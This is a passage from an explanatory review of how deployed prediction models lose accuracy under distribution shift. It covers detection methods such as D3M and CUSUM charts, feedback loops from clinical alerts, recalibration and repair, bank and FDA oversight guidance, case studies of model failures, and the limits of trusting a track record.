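| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The CIFAR-10 column shows the advantage of measuring disagreement. The methods that compare inputs or outputs raised alarms about as often as they would if nothing had changed, while Detectron and D3M detected most of the changed batches. The new images look much like the old ones but are harder to classify, so alternative models are more likely to disagree about them. With batches of 200, D3M detected at least 99% of the changed batches on all three datasets.

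The researchers also used records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on earlier patients lost little accuracy between 2018 and 2021, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and tested it on groups that included more and more patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. Accuracy fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

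These results probably overstate how well D3M would do in a new hospital. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how often it detected the same shifts used in the test, which a hospital could not do for a shift that had not happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on old data, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply that filter, since it needs only old data. Results still varied widely among the selected runs. On heart disease, the detection rate averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

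The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for any given input has not changed, which rules out concept shift. The researchers show that, under this assumption, if a model becomes less accurate, some alternative model that fits the old data must disagree with it more on the new data. They also show the converse, that more disagreement means lower accuracy, but only if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the model's error on old data and κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any set of inputs has changed. The inputs on which two models disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ, and the condition cannot be met if there is any shift. The support for the claim that D3M ignores harmless shifts therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

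Nguyen and colleagues also prove that D3M can miss a real loss of accuracy if the alternative models already disagree as much on old cases as on new ones. This is more likely when the original model was poor, because a looser standard of fit admits more alternatives. In world B, D3M would raise an alarm only at its false alarm rate even if the original model were good, because patients would have the same temperatures as before and the alternative models would disagree no more than usual.

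## Monitoring outcomes and repairing deployed models

In the fever example, only comparing predictions with outcomes could show that the model had become much less accurate, though a day of laboratory results might be enough. Most models are harder to check, because outcomes are rare or late, or because staff act on the predictions and so change the outcomes.

### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a measure of performance over time and triggers an alarm when the measure crosses a preset limit. Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for 100 patients a week, and its predictions add up to 10 deaths. The weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3, so a hospital might set the limit at 19, three standard deviations above the expected 10. This limit would catch a sudden collapse in performance but could miss a smaller, lasting error for months.

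A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the errors instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + observed deaths − predicted deaths − k)

The hospital subtracts an allowance, k, every week so that random variation does not build up. The sum, S, cannot fall below zero, so a run of good weeks does not hide later errors. An alarm goes off when S passes a limit, h. In the table, k is 1.5, h is 12, and the true death rate rises from 10% to 13% at the start of week 5.

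| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 |

The 14 deaths in week 5 are 4 more than predicted, and subtracting 1.5 leaves 2.5. The sum passes 12 in week 10, although no single week comes near the limit of 19. If weekly counts were exactly normal, these settings would detect such a rise after about eight weeks on average and give a false alarm roughly once in six years. Lowering h would make both detection and false alarms happen sooner. The hospital would need a second sum, of predicted minus observed deaths, to catch overestimates like EuroSCORE's.

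Analysts can also track the average error over a recent window, but a short window is noisy and a long one reacts slowly. An adaptive window grows while performance is stable. After each new result, the method compares the older and newer parts of the window. If their averages differ by more than chance would explain, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

### How long detection takes

The time to an alarm depends mostly on the number of outcomes, not the number of predictions. If a model predicts E deaths over some period, the actual number varies by about √E. If the true rate is higher by a fraction r, there will be about rE extra deaths. That excess reaches three standard deviations when rE = 3√E, or

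E = 9/r²

A hospital has to wait until the model has predicted about 100 deaths to detect a 30% rise, but only 9 to detect a doubling. A CUSUM can be slightly faster, but the waiting time grows in the same way as deaths become rarer.

| Patients a week | Death rate | Predicted deaths a week | Time to detect a 30% rise | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 weeks | 1 week |
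| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 weeks | 1 week |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 100 weeks | 9 weeks |

Any delay in learning outcomes adds to the time needed to collect enough cases. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month and expects 5% to default within a year. Two months of loans would supply the 100 predicted defaults needed to detect a 30% rise, but the lender would have to wait a year for their outcomes. It would detect the rise about 14 months after the change, when it had already made 14,000 loans using the faulty model.

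Instead of waiting for defaults, a lender can track missed first payments, which it knows about within weeks. But missed payments can be a misleading proxy for default. In 2020, lenders reported loans with paused payments as up to date, so a chart of missed payments would have looked reassuring even if borrowers could not pay.

### Tracking calibration

Hospitals also have to choose which measure to chart. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* that AUROC is easy to understand but slow to reveal a problem. AUROC can also fail to show a loss of calibration at all, as happened with EuroSCORE. Guan and colleagues describe the same pattern in seven models of acute kidney injury over nine years.

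To track calibration, analysts can regularly fit the equation

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b × logit(f(x))

to recent outcomes, where f(x) is the model's prediction. With perfect calibration, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If b is 1 but a is negative, the model's predictions are too high across the board. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with high risks overstated and low risks understated.

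Stricter checks find problems sooner but are harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues compare three checks for a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A hospital could require a minimum PPV overall, a minimum PPV in each of several patient groups, or predictions that are not overconfident for any group. The last check is the most sensitive, but an alarm might concern only a tiny group, or a model that was poorly calibrated from the start and has not changed since launch.

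### When alerts change the outcomes

All these methods assume that the model does not affect the outcomes it predicts. But hospitals introduce risk alerts so that staff will prevent what the model predicts. TREWS, for example, is a sepsis alert system that estimates the risk of septic shock under standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS alerts made doctors order antibiotics sooner, and that deaths in hospital fell.

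Suppose such a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop septic shock without extra treatment. Its PPV for untreated patients is 40%. Staff treat 80 of the 100, and treatment prevents half of the 32 cases expected among them. The other 16 still occur, as do the 8 expected among the 20 untreated patients. The hospital counts 24 cases and calculates a PPV of 24%, although the model is as good as it was before.

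Retraining on these outcomes can harm patients. The new model estimates such patients' risk at 24%. If the alert threshold is 30%, it no longer flags them, staff stop giving the extra treatment, and the rate of septic shock returns to 40%. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective had the same flaw.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that the better a prognostic model and the treatments it prompts are at preventing harm, the faster the model appears to deteriorate. Refitting the model may then be the wrong response. They recommended including the treatments in the model.

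Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general theory in 2020, under the name performative prediction. A small example shows their main result. Suppose patients have a risk of 40% without treatment, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the actual rate by c points. If developers retrain the model repeatedly,

next prediction = 40 − c × current prediction

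With c at 0.5, the predictions go from 40% to 20%, 30% and 25%, and settle at about 27%. With c at 1, they alternate between 40% and 0% forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for penalties that meet certain conditions, the predictions settle under repeated retraining if they affect the data weakly enough, which here means c below 1. Even then, 27% is the correct risk for patients who receive the usual response to a score of 27%, but a doctor who reads it as the risk without treatment will treat too few people.

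Each remedy has drawbacks. One option is for the hospital to monitor only the flagged patients who did not get the extra treatment. In the example, 8 of those 20 patients have septic shock, which gives the correct 40%. This works if the decision to treat depends only on the model's score. If doctors also withhold the treatment from patients who look well, the rate among the untreated will be too low. Feng and colleagues show in their 2022 paper that a chart of calibration can still detect a change as long as this bias stays constant. Because only a fifth of the flagged patients are monitored, the hospital waits about five times as long for the same number of outcomes. If staff trust the model so much that they treat everyone it flags, there are no untreated patients left to monitor.

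Another option is to give more weight to untreated patients who were likely to be treated, so that a patient with a 20% chance of going untreated counts five times. The hospital must then estimate those chances, which change as doctors' trust in the model changes. Very small chances produce huge weights and false alarms.

Randomising treatment removes the bias. Randomisation may be acceptable for a follow-up appointment, as in the readmission example, but hardly for antibiotics in suspected sepsis. Running a model without showing staff its scores also avoids the bias. Mass General Brigham did this with Epic's second version, but patients don't benefit from a model while its scores are hidden.

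### Repairs and the data they need

Once a hospital or bank knows that a model has become less accurate, it can choose among several repairs. The table lists them roughly in order of how much new data they need.

| Repair | What changes | New data needed |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Which scores trigger an alert | Recent scores, plus some outcomes to set sensitivity or PPV |
| Intercept recalibration | All predicted odds, by the same factor | Enough outcomes to estimate one number |
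| Full recalibration | The level and spread of predictions | Enough to estimate two numbers |
| Refitting | The weight of every input | Enough to estimate all the weights |
| Replacement | The inputs, outcome definition or type of model | A new development dataset and a new validation |

A new threshold can bring the number of alerts back to what staff can handle, but it leaves the probabilities wrong. Recalibration corrects them using the same equation as the calibration check. If prevalence falls from 10% to 2% and nothing else changes, the correct intercept is about −1.7. Unless the recalibration slope is negative, neither repair changes the order in which the model ranks patients, so neither can improve the AUROC.

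Recalibration is often enough when the general level of risk has changed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a drifting event rate. Without updating, the model's calibration intercept moved steadily away from zero, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1. Discrimination was about the same with or without updating. Every updating method largely corrected the intercept, so the more elaborate methods added little. When the event rate was constant, updating made calibration slightly worse, probably because each update fitted some random variation.

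*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* compared methods for updating a mortality model. The study found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies, and its performance depended least on how often analysts updated the model and how much past data they used. Methods that combine new data with the old model may have an advantage when there are few outcomes. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites work suggesting that one such method, Bayesian updating, may improve accuracy more when samples are small.

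These studies do not justify recalibrating a model when its inputs have changed meaning. For example, rescaling the total of Google's flu searches would have left the misleading terms in, whereas ARGO could reduce their weights.

Refitting a model requires deciding how much old data to keep. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes COVID-19 models that used a sliding window of the latest 2,000 patients. A smaller window would have followed the pandemic more closely but contained too few patients for some methods. The researchers tried several repairs, from changing only the intercept to choosing the inputs from scratch.

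Replacing a model discards more evidence than any other repair, so *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* recommends updating existing models instead. Its example is QRISK, a British model of heart disease risk, whose developers update it every year and have also added new inputs. But if the original outcome definition was the problem, as with the billing codes in the first version of Epic's sepsis model, updating the model on the same definition preserves the fault.

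### Guidance for banks

On 17 April 2026 the US bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance that had applied since 2011. The new guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened, and ongoing monitoring for changes in products, clients or markets. When a model's performance differs meaningfully from expectations, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. The same principles apply to models from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

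The regulators neither require these checks nor set a timetable for them. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law resulting from poor model management. The OCC also withdrew its separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, for which the OCC published a framework for examiners later in the year.

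### The FDA and medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has moved towards monitoring but does not yet generally require it. In draft guidance from January 2025, it advised manufacturers to have a plan for monitoring AI devices after launch, because performance can deteriorate in use (quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In October 2026 the draft was still not final, but the agency had made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

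The regulatory path for repairs is clearer. Yoo (2025) describes guidance on "predetermined change control plans", which the FDA first issued in December 2024 and finalised in August 2025. Under such a plan, a manufacturer can describe planned updates when it applies for authorisation, and then make them without a new application each time.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use (Covington, 2025). The agency acknowledged that developers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which do not effectively predict performance in practice (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*). Manufacturers replied that existing rules on complaints, feedback and faulty products were the right way to monitor performance (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted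 devices*). The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that rural hospitals and those serving many poor patients may lack the resources for monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

Complaints are a weak substitute for outcome data when errors are hard to see. A nurse will notice many false alerts, but no one at the bedside can tell that predicted risks have become 30% too low. But the table of detection times suggests that a small hospital could monitor outcomes diligently for a year and still miss such an error, so pooling data across hospitals would probably help more than requiring each one to keep its own monitoring chart.

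ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor AI devices in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that it was still looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and he gave no timetable (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). Meanwhile, the FDA has relaxed its oversight of some software whose recommendations clinicians can review for themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

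### Evidence that monitoring works

The best evidence of early detection comes from businesses that learn outcomes quickly, such as Instacart and the electricity companies during the pandemic. In medicine, Dolin and colleagues describe monitoring as mostly manual and sporadic, and warn that patients may have been harmed by the time clinicians notice that a model's performance has declined. Nurses' complaints, rather than a monitoring chart, led Michigan to switch off its sepsis alerts.

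Tests on past records are more encouraging. Feng and colleagues (2022) applied a CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the pandemic for a version of the model that they left unchanged, while a version that they retrained continually stayed well calibrated. The method can therefore detect a real change in hospital data, but the researchers ran it after the event, so they did not test whether a hospital would have responded in time.

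Recalls offer indirect evidence about when problems appear. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many of the faults behind these early recalls were probably present at launch. If so, the first months are the most important time to monitor. The figures do not show how many of the faults were found through monitoring and how many through complaints.

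An early alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has that authority before they introduce a device. Health Data Management adds that hospitals need to name who can override the device immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides when it is safe to use again.

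## Which warning signs predict failure in advance

A monitoring chart raises an alarm only after a model has made many bad predictions. It would be better to recognise a risky model before using it. The failures described so far suggest seven possible warning signs:

- Few periods: the data cover only a handful of the winters, recessions or price cycles that drive the outcome.
- Proxy inputs: the model relies on proxies or process features.
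- Changeable source: another party can alter how the data arise.
- New use: the model's task differs from the one in its tests.
- Baseline as good: a simple method does about as well.
- No independent validation: nobody has tested the model on data from another site or period.
- Out of range: the inputs lie outside anything in the training data.

In the table, "Before" means a document or public data showed the sign before anyone recognised the failure. "Before*" means someone would first have had to analyse existing records to see it. "After" means the evidence came only from the failure or from later work. A dash means the sign was absent, and a question mark means the published record does not settle it.

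| | Few periods | Proxy inputs | Changeable source | New use | Baseline as good | No independent validation | Out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Before | Before | Before | Before | Before | – | – |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | – | Before | – | Before | Before* | Before | – |
| X-ray models | – | Before | – | Before | Before* | Before | Before* |
| ImageNet classifiers | – | – | – | After | – | Before | – |
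| Loan-loss forecasts, 2020 | Before | Before | – | – | After | ? | Before |
| French electricity demand, 2020 | – | Before | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zillow Offers | Before | Before | – | Before | ? | ? | Before |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, Zillow has a mark for proxy inputs because the Zestimate used asking prices, but most of the homes Zillow bought had no asking price.

### Hindsight and surviving models

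Of the 25 clear instances of a warning sign, 23 were visible before the failure. This count makes the failures look more predictable than they were, because the list of signs comes from these same failures. Someone who drew up a list in 2008 would probably have included other signs that turned out not to matter. The electricity model had only one of the seven signs, yet its error more than tripled during lockdown.

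The table includes no working models, so it cannot show whether a warning sign distinguishes models that fail from models that work. Suppose 20% of models fail, and 85% of the failures use proxy inputs. If 70% of the working models also use them, a model with proxy inputs has a 23% chance of failing, barely above the 20% rate for all models. If only 20% of the working models use them, the chance is 52%.

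Many working models share these warning signs. ARGO estimates flu from Google searches, a proxy whose source can change, and it beat the naive rule in every period tested. The second version of Epic's sepsis model still uses medications and procedures as inputs. Missing validation may be a weak sign for the same reason. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients.

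### Epic's models compared

A fairer comparison includes the models that continued to perform well. Patel and colleagues searched for every external validation of Epic's prediction tools published between January 2018 and August 2025 and found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares the AUROCs Epic reported with the external results.

| Model | Reported by Epic | Outside average | Outside range |
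|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One study |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic built all six models for the same record software, so neither the developer nor the software explains why some did better than others. The number of validation sites doesn't explain it either, because Epic tested the deterioration index, the sepsis model and the end-of-life index at three sites each, and only the deterioration index matched its reported result.

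The definition of the outcome is a more promising explanation, though an incomplete one. The deterioration index predicts an unplanned move to intensive care or a death on the ward. Hospitals record the time of both events, whereas they disagree about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. But missed appointments are just as easy to record, and the performance of the model that predicts them fell furthest. Missed appointments probably depend more on local conditions, such as transport and reminders, than a sick patient's deterioration does.

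The end-of-life index did worse in outside studies partly because it was used for a different purpose. Two of the three studies covered only cancer patients, who are more alike and so harder to rank, and the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.71. Among 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the AUROC was 0.82, still well below Epic's figure.

Two of the three studies behind the sepsis average come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so the average probably counts many patients twice. For one of the Michigan studies, Patel and colleagues used the AUROC of 0.62, which covers only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, instead of the 0.87 for all scores up to discharge. That choice is sensible for an early warning system, but part of the gap between Epic's figures and the average comes from different definitions.

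The deterioration index may partly predict what staff already intend to do, because clinicians decide whether to move a patient to intensive care. The average AUROC does not show how much this contributes to the index's performance. The AUROC also varied widely, from 0.63 among 500 patients with COVID-19 to 0.85 among surgical patients at one Yale New Haven hospital.

### How often models lose accuracy at new sites

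Some loss of accuracy is normal. Most of the 86 radiology algorithms in the review mentioned earlier did worse on external data, and 24% of them lost more than 10%, according to *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists*.

Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare internal and external results for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The loss was more than 10% in 17 of the studies (22%). The two reviews agree closely, though they may include some of the same studies.

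These rates probably understate the true losses, because favourable validations are likely to be published more often. Only 31% of the studies in *Radiology artificial intelligence* used external validation.

A high average can also hide poor individual results. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found an average sensitivity of 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the expected sensitivity in a new external study ranged from 0.32 to 0.99.

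The type of input may help predict which models will perform well on data from new sources. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, one brain scan model was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu. A model based on voice recordings fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups. Voice recordings vary with language and equipment, which may explain the difference, but a few studies are too little evidence for a general rule.

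### Loss of accuracy with time

The most quoted figure on ageing models comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets, which gave 128 combinations. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a randomly chosen later time. They then calculated

relative error = (mean squared error at the later time) / (mean squared error at training)

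and found that performance deteriorated in 91% of the combinations. NannyML's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) turned this into a headline about models in general. NannyML sells monitoring software, so it benefits from the broader reading.

The 128 combinations are far from independent, so the evidence is closer to four cases than to 128. The datasets cover flight delays at 15 American airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four clinics and two weather series from Basel. Storms and holidays can affect several airports at once, and market movements can affect many stocks at once.

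The error measure can also rise when a model has not aged. If a stock's price doubles and the model's percentage error stays the same, its squared error quadruples. Flight delays may be harder to predict in a stormy winter, even for a model trained the week before. Vela and colleagues also do not say how large an increase in error they counted as deterioration. But they left out datasets with abrupt changes, which should have made large losses rarer.

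A different measure compares the old model with a new one on the same data. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) does this for models that predict suicide attempts. For a model trained Δ years before the test year t, it defines the ageing effect as the average over test years of

(AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

If chance is 0.5, a new model scores 0.80 and a three-year-old model scores 0.77, the old model's advantage over chance is 10% smaller than the new one's. A year that is harder to predict lowers both scores, so the drop is not necessarily mistaken for ageing.

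*Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that comparing old and new models on a single test period shows how much retraining would help, but not whether the old model's accuracy has fallen. To show a decline, researchers must test the same model on several later periods, as Vela and colleagues did. Someone deciding whether to retrain needs the comparison between old and new models.

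The evidence of ageing is better in particular fields. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) examined models that find names in text, using a dataset researchers had relied on for about 20 years. It attributes most of the performance loss on newer text to changes over time, not to repeated use of the old test set.

Vela and colleagues found that models trained on the same data aged differently, which may be their most useful result. On one dataset, a linear regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network worked well for a year and then broke down. Information about the data alone could not have predicted both outcomes.

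### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Internal validation cannot be used to choose between them, so the choice depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers a network starts from.

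Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. With S people still susceptible in a population of N, the number infected, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D

Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the daily transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. We can estimate this difference from those weeks' data, but not β and D separately. Infections grow by about 10% a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 5 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. Both models fit the early data equally well, so their accuracy on it can't show which forecast to trust.

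D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random starting points. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the images, and a copy's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

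They found the same problem in medicine. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the types of camera in the training data, but their AUROCs varied more on a new type. Two of the copies had about equally good calibration on the old cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. In genetics, they built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from nearly interchangeable sets of genetic variants. The models' performance on British people was only weakly related to their performance on others (rank correlation 0.135).

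Developers can measure underspecification before deployment by training several copies of a model, confirming that they score about the same on held-out data, and running all of them on a stress test, such as images from an unfamiliar camera. If the stress-test scores vary widely, the held-out score did not determine how the model would behave. D3M later applied a similar idea to models already in use.

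Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence, because the copies may share a flaw. For example, when all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one source, every copy could have learned to recognise that source. Average accuracy on the pixelated images was only 19.7%, so the loss common to all the copies was far larger than the differences between them. Underspecification therefore explains why some failures are unpredictable, but it probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy these image models lost.

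### Withholding the extremes on purpose

A more direct test is to remove a kind of case from the training data and see whether the model can handle it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They removed all data from times when a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) was present anywhere. For comparison, they trained another version with the same amount of data removed at random, but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five copies of each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

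Global accuracy did not reveal that the version trained without strong cyclones could not predict them. It was about as accurate as the other versions for global weather and cyclone paths. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Category 5 storms fall below about 970 hectopascals in these data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the other versions fell below that level. The version trained without strong cyclones never went below 980, and at first it predicted that the storm would weaken.

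The model could learn from strong storms in other regions if they were of a similar kind. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, the model still predicted some Category 5 storms in that basin. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, probably because different physical processes drive them. Whether a case falls outside the training range is therefore a crude warning sign, and it matters more whether the training data contain cases that work in the same way.

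Newer models have since done well on extremes. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that Google's WeatherNext Cyclones matched the accuracy of leading operational models while predicting the path, strength and size of storms from 2023 to 2025 a day or more further ahead. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that another AI model, FGN, predicted the locations of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than the main European physics-based system, although it underestimated peak winds. These models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result.

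The finding in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* may partly reflect the selection of cases by their outcome. Suppose the ideal forecast for every day is 30°C, with a standard deviation of 2°C. On days that turn out hotter than 34°C, that forecast is more than 4°C too low, and on days hotter than 36°C it is more than 6°C too low. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that forecast errors that grow with the size of the record don't prove that a model cannot extrapolate. A list of famous model failures has a similar bias because its cases are also selected by their outcome.

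They compared four AI models that predict a range of outcomes with the European physics-based system, using scores that penalised false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records, though results for wind were mixed. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) also found that AI models had an advantage on heat records in every region considered, and confirmed this with weather station data.

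Results still depend on how heavily the measure weights false alarms. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, about 99% of one model's improvement on heat records came from cases in which no record occurred. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise finds that the ranking of AI and physics-based models depends strongly on the measure. A local record may resemble weather from another region in the model's training data, so these comparisons are a milder test than withholding every strong cyclone from training.

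Researchers have less often run withheld tests on tabular data, such as the records used in credit scoring and medical diagnosis. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers a benchmark for such tests and notes that shift in tabular data had received little attention despite the data's importance in these fields.

Canals-Cerdá ran such a test when he withheld data from the Great Recession from his car loan model, which then predicted too few defaults. The result would have warned banks not to trust the model in an unfamiliar downturn, but it would also have led them to expect too low a prediction in 2020, when the error was in the opposite direction.

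## How far past success justifies trust in a model

Banks could have used Canals-Cerdá's test on the Great Recession to predict what would happen in the pandemic only if the two downturns had been alike. Anyone who relies on a track record assumes that the future will be like the past in the ways that matter. Philosophers, earth scientists and economists have long argued about what could justify that assumption.

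### The argument and its premises

The reasoning behind trust in a proven model is short:

1. The model has predicted well so far.
2. The new cases are like the old ones in the respects that matter.
3. So the model will probably predict well on the new cases.

Validation provides evidence that a model worked on past cases. The argument for trusting it on new cases depends mostly on the premise that they are similar to the past ones. A track record cannot establish this similarity because it contains only past cases.

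Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions without an error. If the next case comes from the same source, we can be 95% confident that its chance of error is at most about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of predictions). But suppose there is also a 10% chance that conditions have changed, in which case the model would be wrong half the time. The overall chance of error is then up to

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.3%

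After 100,000 faultless predictions, the risk would still be 5.0%. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible change in conditions, and a longer record of the same kind does not reduce it.

Any two groups of patients are alike in some ways and different in others. It is also hard to tell which differences matter, because that depends on what the model uses and what causes the outcome, and users may know neither. In the earlier fever example, patients in worlds A and B had the same temperatures but very different risks of infection.

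David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that it is circular to argue that new cases will probably resemble old ones because they usually have, since this assumes that the future will resemble the past. His argument applies equally to all predictions, so a reason to trust one model less than another has to come from specific evidence about what might change.

### Models of open systems

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can show a model of a natural system to be true. Oreskes and her colleagues were concerned about models that informed public policy, such as those used to assess a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Proof is possible in a closed system such as mathematics, where the meaning of every symbol is fixed. Natural systems are open,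 because modellers never know all the inputs and something they left out can always affect the outcome.

A correct prediction does not prove a model true, since a false model can make the same prediction. In a simple groundwater model, for example, water levels depend on the ratio between how much rain soaks in and how easily water flows through the rock. If modellers overestimate both by a factor of two, the calculated levels are still right, but the water in the model moves twice as fast as it should. The model could match the water level in every well and still predict that leaked waste will reach a river in 50 years when it will take 100.

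Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models against later events. None of the models had predicted those events accurately. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood the system or failed to anticipate a change in it, such as a change in climate. Several modellers had fitted their models to short records that did not cover the range of natural conditions.

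The logical argument has limited practical use. It applies to every general claim about nature, so it cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one, and a hospital needs accurate predictions more than a true model. The five audits are more informative, although five models are too few to estimate how often such models fail. The researchers still accept that successful predictions make a model more credible, especially when they are numerous and varied.

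### Adequacy for a purpose

Scientists usually know that their models are false in some respects, because they deliberately simplified them. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) therefore proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. By her main definition, a model is adequate if people who use it in a specified way, under specified conditions, are very likely to achieve that purpose.

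One of her examples is a model that predicts, when a hurricane is near, whether the sea will rise to dangerous levels along the American coast within 48 hours. A full description of its use includes the forecasters, their method and the background conditions, such as a climate like today's. Listing these conditions makes the similarity premise explicit. If the climate changes enough, the model's record no longer applies to its use.

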